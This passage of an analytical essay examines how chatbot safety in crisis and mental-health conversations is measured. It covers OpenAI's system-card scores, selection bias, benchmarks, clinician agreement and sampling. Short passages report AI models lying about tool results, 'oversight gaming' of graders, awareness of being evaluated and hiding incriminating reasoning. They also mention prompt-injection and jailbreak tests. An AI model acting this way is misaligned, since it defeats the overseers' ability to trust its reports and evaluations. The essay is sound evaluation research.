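This resembles regression to the mean but has a different cause. Regression to the mean occurs because a chatbot doesn't answer a prompt identically every time, so some of the failures in a collection are bad luck, and the same model will do better on a second attempt. A developer can remove this effect by running the old model again after choosing the prompts, as OpenAI seems to have done with the August version of GPT-5. In the example, Model A would fail its ten prompts every time, so rerunning it wouldn't remove B's advantage, which exists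 because the test contains all of A's weak points and only half of B's.

The size of the false improvement depends on how many failures the two models share. If A and B shared nine of their ten failures, the test would show a reduction of only 10%. Selection alone could produce the reduction of about 90% on OpenAI's test for psychosis and mania only if the August and October versions of GPT-5 shared about 10% of their failures, which is unlikely for two versions of the same model.

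OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) allows a rough check because it includes scores for GPT-5 Thinking, a related model that reasons at length before it answers and apparently did not receive the October update. On the mental-health test, GPT-5 Thinking failed 29% less often than the August default model, while the October default model failed 93% less often. Selection could explain a 29% reduction, but hardly a 93% one. The check is imperfect because OpenAI may have put some of GPT-5 Thinking's own failures into the test. The October model had very probably improved on conversations like those in the test, but the test could not show whether it had also begun to fail on other kinds.

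A developer can avoid the bias by drawing the prompts before it tests either model, for example at random from conversations that clinicians recognise as crises. In the example above, A and B would then each fail about one prompt in ten. But the test would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 conversations, and both models would handle nearly all of them well. A smaller test could keep the difficult prompts and add a random sample of those the old model passed, with each sampled prompt weighted to represent the many left out. B's other five failures could then appear in that sample.

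### OpenAI's scores after October 2025

OpenAI published the GPT-5.1 addendum on 12 November 2025, sixteen days after it first published scores for mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, followed on 11 December. All three sets of scores use the metric "not_unsafe", the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. Each cell below gives the mental-health score, then the emotional-reliance score.

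| Model | October 2025 | November 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.273 / 0.507 | 0.251 / 0.688 | |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.926 / 0.976 | 0.944 / 0.986 | |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | | 0.883 / 0.945 | 0.883 / 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | | | 0.995 / 0.938 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | | 0.466 / 0.812 | |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | | 0.684 / 0.785 | 0.684 / 0.785 |
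| GPT-5.2 Thinking | | | 0.915 / 0.955 |

The August model's score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.688 between October and November, which means 37% fewer failures from a model that OpenAI had already replaced. The test included more than 1,000 conversations, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI had warned in October that the new evaluations "may evolve over time", and it presumably revised the prompts or the grader, although it didn't mention a revision in the November document.

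The revision hardly affected the comparison between models on emotional reliance, since failures fell by about 95% from August to October in both documents. It changed the self-harm results much more. In the October document, OpenAI's score for conversations about self-harm intent rose from 0.874 for the August model to 0.933 for its successor, a 47% reduction in failures. The November document shows no improvement, with both models at 0.893. For requests for self-harm instructions, the revision increased the reduction in failures from 44% to 60%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of self-harm conversations, so some of these changes may be noise.

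In December, OpenAI merged its two self-harm categories, intent and instructions, into one. GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 0.958 on intent and 0.950 on instructions in November, but it scored 0.937 on the merged category. An average of the two earlier scores would fall between them, so something besides the merger must have changed. OpenAI says that it takes comparison scores from the latest versions of older models and that its evaluations vary somewhat between runs.

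GPT-5.1's scores for mental health and emotional reliance, by contrast, are identical to three decimal places in November and December. OpenAI may have copied them instead of running the models again. Copying is harmless if the prompts and the grader stayed the same, but OpenAI doesn't say in the December document whether they did. The largest gain in that document, a drop in the mental-health failure rate from 11.7% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.5% for GPT-5.2 Instant, depends on their having stayed the same. OpenAI also wrote that the GPT-5.2 models especially improved on emotional reliance, but the Instant model's score fell from 0.945 to 0.938.

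### When the test and real traffic disagree

The November document is unusual because OpenAI also described how GPT-5.1 did in production traffic. It had given some users the new models in an online experiment and measured how often the models gave undesired replies about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Undesired replies were so rare, and the experiment so small, that OpenAI warned of wide error bars. It published the direction of each change but no rates.

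GPT-5.1 Instant failed the mental-health test about twice as often as the October model, a change that OpenAI called a slight regression. It seemed to do slightly better in real traffic, with low statistical confidence. On emotional reliance, it did worse in both the test and real traffic. GPT-5.1 Thinking also did worse than its predecessor on the emotional-reliance test, but it did better in real traffic, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. Early self-harm figures from real traffic were neutral for the Instant model and better for the Thinking model, with low confidence for both.

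So in the one comparison where the production evidence was strong, the test scores moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI says this is because its tests come closer to a worst case. They are typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns contain a past model's bad replies, and the new model has to recover. A model could easily get better at ordinary conversations and worse at these. Both kinds of conversation matter, but a reader who had only the test scores would have concluded that GPT-5.1 Thinking had become worse for users at risk of emotional dependence.

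The GPT-5.2 document gives no production figures for mental health or emotional reliance, but it does give one for deception, such as a model lying about what a tool returned. OpenAI reported that its monitors found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's production traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI has not given an absolute rate of this kind for crisis replies.

### Where the series breaks

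Before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests with simulated users for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A simulated user reacts to what the model has just written, so two models soon face different conversations. This is more realistic than giving every model the same prepared conversation, but the test is no longer strictly fixed. The system card also has separate sections for challenging prompts and representative ones. On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 Thinking generally did about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking, with a statistically significant improvement on self-harm.

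By September 2026 the metric had changed too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its written replies. OpenAI runs these tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, but it turned on the teen protections for the under-18 tests. It also warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. GPT-5.2 Instant's 0.995 from December therefore can't serve as a baseline for Astra.

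That leaves comparisons between a model and its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests drawn from production. Linking such comparisons into a chain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and onwards to Astra, would compound the selection bias. For example, a developer might release six equally good models in a row, each sharing half its failures with the one before. If the developer tested each new model on its predecessor's failures, each of the five comparisons would show a false 50% reduction, and together they would imply that failures had fallen by 97%.

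Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI recognises the problem in one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. It explains that older models score lower on this test because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The same reasoning applies to crisis conversations chosen because earlier models mishandled them.

### MentalHealthBench

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a test that anyone can run. It covers both emergencies and more ordinary conversations. OpenAI said that most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies and measured success with broad, predefined criteria, which left a gap in what was known about ordinary conversations.

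*OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, an article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, describes the evaluation set, which contains 1,215 synthetic conversations written to reflect general patterns of use without exposing anyone's private messages. The users in them are adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, carers and clinicians. Non-acute conversations make up 53.5% of the set, high-severity ones 18.2% and emergencies 28.3% (about 344 conversations).

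More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good reply and a third reviewed them. The criteria cover things such as empathy, accuracy, asking for context and judging urgency, and each carries between −10 and 10 points according to its clinical importance. OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, but only about the non-acute conversations.

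OpenAI collected four replies from each model and had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its own models, grade them. According to Diario TI, the results show that models have improved but still struggle to ask for the right context and to match their response to the urgency of the situation. The second weakness matters most in a crisis, where a model can underreact to a suicide plan or send someone who is having a bad week to an emergency room.

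Because the set is open, other researchers can test conclusions drawn from it by having a competitor's model or clinicians grade the same replies. They can also look for harm that average scores can hide. Suppose a reply earns 8 points for warmth and 7 for a useful next step but loses 10 for describing a suicide method. If the points are added, it still gets 5 out of 15, the same as a bland but harmless reply. Researchers with the criteria can count how often each model triggers the negative ones. With four replies to each conversation, they can also count how many conversations drew at least one dangerous reply.

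OpenAI still influences the result of an open evaluation, because it designed the set, chose the grader and published the scores. Diario TI therefore advises readers to treat the scores as OpenAI's own findings, not as independent clinical validation. The choice of grader is probably a smaller concern than the conversations and criteria. When *HealthBench-Psych* had three companies' models grade the same replies, the models ranked the chatbots almost identically. But the conversations and criteria stay the same whichever model does the grading, and outsiders can't compare the synthetic conversations with the private ones they are meant to resemble.

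A high score would also have limited meaning. *HealthBench-Psych* cautions that such scores measure adherence to a rubric on fixed conversations, and that readers should not treat them as evidence that a model is safe for crisis response.

### How the mix of topics hides failures

OpenAI acknowledges that MentalHealthBench's topics do not occur in the same proportions as in ChatGPT. Any average over the set therefore depends on how many conversations of each kind its designers included. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health* that the research organisation RAND posted, shows how much this can matter in HealthBench, OpenAI's older medical test. It identified 332 of the test's 5,000 conversations as mental-health conversations.

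Of the 332 mental-health conversations, about 89 (26.8%) were about postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) about suicidal crisis, five (1.5%) about eating disorders and three (0.9%) about psychosis. A model that scored zero instead of full marks on all 15 suicidal-crisis conversations would lose 4.5 percentage points on the mental-health average, but it could make up the loss by scoring 17 points higher on postpartum depression. The same 15 failures would lower its overall HealthBench score by 0.3 points.

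The analysis also compared mental-health scores with overall scores, using a sample of 500 conversations. Each system's mental-health score was between 0.034 below and 0.047 above its overall score, so the overall score was a reasonable guide to the mental-health average. The problem is that this average counts a model's replies to new mothers about six times as much as its replies to people in suicidal crisis.

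Reporting each topic separately would solve the weighting problem, but the rare topics have too few conversations to give precise failure rates. HealthBench has only three conversations about psychosis, so a model that mishandles half of all such conversations would still pass all three one time in eight. If a model failed one of HealthBench's 15 suicidal crises, its true failure rate on similar conversations could be anywhere from 0.2% to 32% (the 95% confidence interval). MentalHealthBench allows a much more precise estimate because it includes 344 emergencies. A model that failed none of them would have a true failure rate below about 0.9% on similar emergencies.

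The analysis recommends, among other changes, that benchmark developers disclose each benchmark's mix of topics, report types of failure and compare models with human experts. A model's score of 80% might be near the best anyone achieves or far below it, and a clinician's score on the same conversations would help readers tell which.

### How a fixed set wears out

A test loses value once a developer trains on it. For example, OpenAI tests its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent inside an email or another tool's output. On one of these tests, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.575 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.997. OpenAI disclosed that the test and its training data were parts of the same dataset, so the result doesn't represent how well the model would resist new attacks. In the same document, OpenAI states that the data for its cyber-safety tests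 did not overlap with the training set. It doesn't say whether the mental-health test data did.

An open set such as MentalHealthBench is especially vulnerable because copies of its conversations and criteria will spread across the web, and a developer could train on them without intending to.

A developer can also make a test less reliable without training on any of its items, by using it too often. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 5%, and runs each on 1,000 conversations. The measured rates will differ by chance, and the lowest will typically be about 3.7%. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, it will report a reduction of about a quarter that didn't happen. Testing the chosen version again, on conversations that weren't used to choose it, would reveal this.

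Some tests become so easy that chance can hide the difference between models. With a score of 0.995, GPT-5.2 Instant would fail about five conversations in 1,000. A model with half that failure rate would still fail five or more in about one in nine tests of that size, and a model that was no better would fail two or fewer in about one in eight. OpenAI introduced its production-based tests because earlier ones had become relatively saturated, and it has since retired two prompt-injection tests for the same reason. It also removed from one jailbreak test the prompts that all its models consistently handled safely. This makes the remaining differences easier to see, but the test will not detect it if a later model starts to fail on the removed prompts.

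When a developer replaces a saturated test with a harder one built from recent failures, scores start low again and climb quickly. The developer can report large gains with each new test, whether or not the chatbot is improving in real conversations.

Fixed prompts also become outdated as teenagers' slang changes and people begin to talk to chatbots by voice or rely on the chatbots' memory of earlier chats. OpenAI's conversations have another problem because their earlier turns contain replies from old models. A new model that would never have written those replies is therefore tested on situations it is less and less likely to meet.

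Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. The Astra card uses "metagaming" to mean a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. If the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". OpenAI lists awareness of evaluation as a limitation of its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its authorised limits. It also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning may not reveal every case.

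These findings do not concern crisis conversations. However, training rewards responses that score well, and a stock test conversation is easy to recognise because its tidy message states a plan, a method and a time. A model could learn to respond carefully to such messages and less carefully when a real user rambles, although there is little obvious reason for a model to treat a suicidal user better in a test. The developer could check for this by matching test conversations with real ones on the same topic and scoring both with the same grader. A model that passes 99% of the test conversations and 93% of the real ones may be reacting to the test, but the matched conversations might also differ in difficulty.

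### A set that could last

A workable design would start with a large pool of conversations, chosen by what the user writes, not by how any model replied. An outside body would publish a small random sample and keep the rest sealed. Clinicians and researchers could use the public sample to see what the test is like and dispute its criteria. Because the sample is random, a model should score about the same on both parts. If it scores 97% on the public part and 88% on the sealed part, the developer has probably trained on the published conversations.

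The outside body must keep the sealed part out of the developer's training data, which is difficult because testing a model on the developer's servers means sending the prompts there. The developer could agree not to store them or install the model on a computer that the outside body controls. The outside body could also retire each conversation after a few uses. OpenAI already keeps some material separate in its own jailbreak tests, where an attacking model that it had not used for training wrote half the prompts. But OpenAI controls both halves, so outsiders have to trust that it kept them separate.

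To keep up with new language and new products, the outside body would replace part of the set every year and keep the rest. Suppose it replaces 300 of 1,000 conversations, and the new ones happen to be harder:

| | 700 retained conversations | 300 new conversations | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 90% pass | 75% pass | 85.5% pass |
| This year's model | 93% pass | 85% pass | 90.6% pass |

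Last year's model also passed 90% of the old set. If the outside body published only each model's score on its own year's set, the scores would be 90% and 90.6%, and the public would conclude that almost nothing had improved. Running last year's model on the new set shows that it fails 14.5% of the conversations, while this year's model fails 9.4%, a reduction of 35%. This comparison would have the bias described at the start of this section if the new conversations were ones that last year's model was known to have failed. OpenAI has done something similar on a small scale. After it updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card.

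The grader should stay fixed too. A developer can withdraw or quietly update a model it hosts, so the outside body should use a grader whose files it holds. It should also store every reply so that, when a better grader becomes available, it can regrade the old replies along with the new ones and publish both sets of scores. In the meantime, clinicians still have to check the fixed grader on a sample of each new model's replies.

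To test an old model on new conversations, however, the outside body needs the model itself, not just its old replies. The developer would have to keep the model available for testing after withdrawing it from users.

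## Who should label the conversations, and how many labels are needed?

To check a detection classifier or a grader, people have to read conversations and decide which ones show a crisis and which replies are bad. A developer can give this work to its own staff or to clinicians it hires. Outside labellers add the most if they don't know which model or month a reply came from, are paid the same whatever they find, and also read conversations that the classifier didn't flag.

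### What labellers should and shouldn't see

A labeller who knows which model wrote a reply may record an improvement that didn't happen. Suppose an old and a new model each give 20 bad replies in 100, 10 of them borderline. A clinician who knows which replies came from the new model, and that the company has spent months on it, lets half of its borderline replies pass. She records 20 bad replies for the old model and 15 for the new one, a 25% reduction.

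To prevent this, whoever runs the study can remove dates and model names and shuffle the two models' replies together. Labellers may still recognise a model by its style, and asking them to guess which model wrote each reply can test for this. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Labellers also shouldn't know whether the classifier flagged a conversation, because a clinician who expects signs of suicide is more likely to find one in an ambiguous line.

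Labelling only the flagged conversations can't uncover the cases that a classifier missed. Suppose it flags 2,000 conversations and labellers confirm 1,000 of them. Its sensitivity is 91% if it missed another 100 cases, but only 20% if it missed another 4,000. The labellers would read the same 2,000 conversations either way.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Even blinded, independent clinicians may disagree about what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and substance use. Four models wrote 90 replies each, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model wrote which. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, they scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors,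 including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or noise. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor. For a single psychiatrist's scores, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors.

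Agreement was lowest on the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while another gave only scores of 3, 4 and 5. If a reply needed a 3 to pass, the failure rate on this factor would be at least 92% using the first psychiatrist's scores and zero using the second's. So if a developer changed its panel of clinicians between two reports, its failure rate could shift even if the chatbot stayed the same.

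Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and traced their disagreement to different clinical frameworks. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. The researchers describe the other two approaches as engagement-centred and culturally informed. They argue that averaging scores from different frameworks produces a compromise that matches no clinician's judgement.

In *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), Kiana Jafari says that even 1,000 experts wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers had polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. More experts can't supply a correct score if none exists, but a large panel would still be useful because it could show what share of psychiatrists would accept a given reply.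 Three people can't show that, especially since the researchers had selected them for their different backgrounds.

The low correlations also make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. An intraclass correlation falls when the replies resemble each other, because the raters have little real difference to agree on. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by only about half a point on average. The study's abstract reports the most disagreement for suicide and self-harm, but its detailed results show slightly more for replies about hallucinations (0.602 points) than for those about suicidal ideation (0.598).

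More seriously, the methods section describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but the results section treats higher scores on the two harm factors as more harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest on empathy and boundaries also gave the highest harm scores, which the researchers take as a sign that this psychiatrist applied one coherent, demanding framework. If 5 meant the least harm, the same psychiatrist was the most lenient on harm, and that interpretation fails. The boundary scores don't depend on which way the harm scale runs.

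### A rubric that produced agreement

Clinicians agreed much more closely when they used VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed by the mental-health company Spring Health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026), six of the company's clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three reading each one. They judged five areas, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the person to human care. They rated each area as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

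The correction is easy to follow with the study's own counts. Three clinicians rating five areas of 90 conversations produce 1,350 pairs of ratings, and 1,121 of those pairs matched, or 83%. Some would have matched even if the clinicians had handed out ratings blindly. They used the four ratings about 34%, 31%, 24% and 12% of the time, so two ratings drawn at random would match with a probability of 0.34² + 0.31² + 0.24² + 0.12², or about 28%. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

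kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With unrounded figures this gives 0.765, in line with the 0.77 that Bentley calculated using a close relative of kappa called Krippendorff's alpha.

OpenAI reported its clinicians' agreement as a plain percentage, 71% to 77%, which includes matches that would occur by chance. The number of chance matches depends on how often the clinicians reject a reply. The table below assumes that two clinicians each accept or reject every reply and that both reject the same share.

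| Share of replies each clinician rejects | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

In the last row, two clinicians who agree 77% of the time would both reject only 8.5% of the replies, and just one of them would reject another 23%. They would agree much more about which replies are fine than about which are bad. OpenAI could publish the full table of paired ratings so that anyone could calculate kappa.

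Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha and got 0.15 overall, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain most of the difference in agreement between VERA-MH and the Stanford study. The rubrics are one likely reason for it. The psychiatrists rated qualities such as empathy on a five-point scale, whereas the Spring Health clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave a valid round-the-clock crisis resource. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that breaking the rubric into narrow questions, most of them answerable with yes or no, made ratings more consistent.

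The tasks and the raters differed too. The psychiatrists scored replies about many kinds of mental illness, while the Spring Health clinicians dealt only with suicide risk. The clinicians were psychologists, counsellors and therapists from a single company, who trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley acknowledges that their shared workplace may have inflated their agreement. Nobody has had the Stanford psychiatrists use the VERA-MH rubric, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed to the difference.

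A detailed rubric doesn't settle a dispute between clinical frameworks, because its designers have already taken a side. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot that doesn't ask about safety or suicidal thoughts when there may be a risk has "high potential for harm". The clinicians recorded this failure in 144 of 270 ratings. A psychiatrist who believes asking too early drives people away could apply the rule consistently and still disagree with it.

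Even with this rubric, the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst, accounting for 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs. A single item can move a conversation from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", so two clinicians who disagree only on that item can give opposite ratings.

The study also tested four language models as graders. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, which is possible because a majority vote is less erratic than one person's rating. But the four graders caught only 77% to 85% of the 106 ratings that the majority had put at "high potential for harm", missing 16 to 24 each. Overall agreement can be high despite these misses because it also counts the harmless replies.

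Agreement also varied with the chatbot. As a grader, GPT-4o matched the clinicians' majority almost perfectly on conversations with GPT-4o (0.92) but less well on conversations with Gemini 3 (0.71). The clinicians were also most consistent with each other on GPT-4o, so the gap may not mean that a grader is better at judging chatbots from its own family. In practice runs, the clinicians had been less consistent on chatbots that wrote longer, more complex replies. Whatever the cause, this variation is another reason to check a grader against new human labels for each chatbot.

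The VERA-MH study discloses that all its authors worked for Spring Health and held equity in it. But they published the simulated conversations and the clinicians' ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the agreement or have other clinicians rate the same conversations. Spring Health has since expanded the test from 10 simulated personas to 100, and the 0.77 applies to the 10-persona version.

### The audit of Ash

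Real conversations are harder to share and much harder to label, because few of them show a crisis. *Beyond Simulations* used 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Half were from September 2025 and half from December, and all the users had agreed to share their data for research.

A language-model judge flagged 800 conversations for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's safety classifier had detected 456 of these, and each detection triggers a banner with crisis resources. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in its replies in 77 of those. In the remaining three, all about self-harm, the user received none. The paper counts all three as failures, even though one of these users had received crisis resources a week earlier and later reported that the urge had passed.

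The paper divides these three failures by the 800 flagged conversations and gets 0.38%. But the 800 include 264 in which clinicians found no risk, and 318 that the judge had flagged only once or twice, below December's threshold of three. Applying that threshold to both months would leave 482 conversations, and the three failures would be 0.62% of them. The three failures are 3.8% of the 80 conversations with a confirmed risk that the classifier had missed.

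In an earlier version of the paper, clinicians read only the flagged conversations. They could not find failures in conversations the judge had missed, so the count of three failures was a minimum. The later version adds a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations, which clinicians labelled without seeing the judge's or the classifier's decisions. They found a risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five conversations in which the clinicians found no risk.

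When a sensitivity of 100% is based on six cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. A judge that catches only 54% of cases would still catch all six about once in 40 tries.

The paper also estimates the highest plausible failure rate with the "rule of three": if something never happens in n cases, its true rate is probably below 3/n. No failures in 600 conversations gives an upper limit of 0.5%. However, only 1% of the sampled conversations showed a risk, so if Ash failed in 0.5% of all conversations, it would fail about half the people at risk. The failure rate among people at risk is estimated from the same six cases as the judge's sensitivity, so it is just as uncertain.

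The paper then adjusts the three known failures for cases the judge may have missed. Dividing 3 by a sensitivity of 54% gives about 5.5 failures in 20,000 conversations. This assumes that the judge misses failures no more often than it misses other risky conversations. The assumption is doubtful because Ash may also miss the coded or indirect messages that the judge misses, and users are most likely to get no help in those conversations.

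Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from the company. Slingshot AI can't publish the transcripts without exposing its users, so outsiders can't relabel them as they can with VERA-MH. Still, the random sample makes this audit more informative than anything OpenAI has published about its detection classifier.

### How large a random sample has to be

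Suicidal planning or intent is probably rarer among users of a general assistant than suicide and self-harm risk is in conversations with a mental-health app. To estimate a share p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, labellers need a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For OpenAI's 0.15% and a margin of 0.02 percentage points, p is 0.0015 and d is 0.0002, which gives a sample of about 144,000. It would contain only about 216 true cases. At five minutes per item, reading the sample would take 12,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's figure counts users, so each item could be everything a person wrote to ChatGPT in a week. A sample of 600 would contain no true cases about 41% of the time.

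Comparing two periods takes even more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.15% to 0.12%, labellers would have to review about 235,000 items from each period.

When cases are this rare, mistakes by the labellers matter as much as mistakes by a classifier. If a clinician wrongly sees suicidal intent in one ordinary item per 1,000, the sample of 144,000 will produce about 144 false cases on top of the 216 true ones, and the estimate will rise from 0.15% to 0.25%. A second clinician should therefore read every item the first marks as a case, which adds only about 360 readings.

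Measuring a failure rate takes far fewer labels, because bad replies are more common than crises. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 65% reduction, clinicians need to read about 105 replies from each model if the rate falls from 20% to 7%, and about 1,230 if it falls from 2% to 0.7%. A large developer could afford to have clinicians label either number.

These calculations assume that the clinicians share a standard. Suppose some are stricter than others, and the share of replies each one marks as failures varies around the profession's average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An average over three clinicians then has a margin of error of about 11 points, however many replies they read. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take 43 clinicians. If the same clinicians score both models, the comparison between the models is more reliable than either model's failure rate,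 because a strict clinician is strict with both.

### Combining human and automated labels

Labellers can label fewer than 144,000 items if researchers use the classifier to help choose them. In stratified sampling, researchers divide the traffic into groups, draw a random sample from each, and weight each group's result by its share of the traffic.

The classifier from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 0.22% of users, and just over half of the flags are correct. If labellers read the conversations of about 2,200 flagged users and 30,300 unflagged ones, they would probably find about nine missed cases among the unflagged, and the margin of error would again be 0.02 percentage points. The total is 32,500 labels, less than a quarter of what a simple random sample needs.

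The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, as long as the researcher knows each group's share of the traffic and samples at random within each group. With a poor classifier, the researcher needs more labels to reach the same precision.

The researcher could also use the classifier's scores to form a third group of near misses. If 90% of the missed cases were among the 2% of users whose scores came closest to a flag, about 7,500 labels would be enough in theory. But about 4,600 of those labels would come from the remaining users and would probably include no cases. By the rule of three, finding zero cases in 4,600 users is compatible with a rate as high as 0.065%, more than three times the intended margin. To rule out more hidden cases than the margin allows, labellers would have to read the conversations of about 14,700 of these users without finding a case.

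Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two kinds of label. The automated system labels all the traffic, people label a random sample of it, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the automated figure:

estimate = average automated label on all items + average of (human label − automated label) on the sample

The Ash audit provides enough data to try this. With three flags as the threshold, the judge flagged 2.41% of the 20,000 conversations. In the random sample of 600, it flagged 1.83% and the clinicians found a risk in 1.00%. The correction is therefore −0.83 points, which gives an estimate of 1.58%. Its margin of error is about 0.73 points, only slightly smaller than the 0.80 from the clinicians' labels alone, because the judge's false alarms were almost as common as the true cases. A variant of the method gives the automated labels less weight when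 they are unreliable. With the best weight here, about 0.55, the estimate is 1.3% and the margin is 0.54 points. All these margins are rough because the clinicians found only six cases.

The methods compare as follows for the 0.15% example, assuming the classifier has labelled enough traffic to make the flagged share practically exact.

| Method | Human labels for a margin of 0.02 points |
|---|---|
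| Simple random sample | 144,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 125,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 81,000 |
| Stratified sample of flagged and unflagged users | 32,500 |

Prediction-powered inference does less well here because its human labels come from a simple random sample. Even 81,000 randomly chosen users would include only about 180 whom the classifier had flagged. The method works better for rare events when the human-labeled sample is stratified and the labels are weighted accordingly.

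The classifier doesn't have to be accurate for the method to work, but the human-labeled sample has to come from the same traffic as the automated labels, not from an earlier year's. The developer also has to score every conversation with the same version of the classifier, and can't have trained it on the sampled conversations, because it would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. The method treats the human labels as correct, so any gap in the clinicians' taxonomy carries over to the corrected figure.

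The same correction works for a grader. In the earlier example of a model that learned to add a crisis line to every reply, the grader rejected 3% of the replies and the clinicians rejected 24%. Suppose the grader has scored 100,000 such replies and clinicians then label a random sample of 400. The correction raises the estimate by 21 percentage points to 24%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This estimate is hardly more precise than one from the clinicians' 400 labels alone, but the automated grades no longer bias it.

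## What have outside tests found?

Outsiders can't draw a random sample of ChatGPT's traffic for clinicians to label, so they write or simulate conversations and see how the chatbots respond. Most of their results support OpenAI's claim that its newer models handle crises better than its older ones, but they give much less support to any particular percentage.

### Transluce's 157 simulated users

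The broadest of these tests is Transluce's evaluation, published on 31 August 2026. It covers 77 variants of models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and four other developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with the chatbots, an average of about four between each user and each variant. A typical conversation had about 20 messages.

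Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, including endorsing suicide, reinforcing a delusion and helping the user connect with other people. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the list. Transluce describes half the behaviours as clinically validated, with a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half as exploratory.

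Transluce used human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data about real traffic to check the simulated users and the judges. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce patterns, not the conversations. The simulated users can therefore reflect only what the companies' scans picked up. Someone who writes about suicide in coded language that the scans miss may have no counterpart among the 157 simulated users. But Transluce has released the transcripts, user profiles, rubrics and more than a million judging results, so anyone who doubts the judges can have clinicians or another model regrade the conversations.

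The older models GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Transluce also found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users with human support much more often than the older ones. But Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that the Chinese models reinforced delusional thinking more often and rarely directed users to human support.

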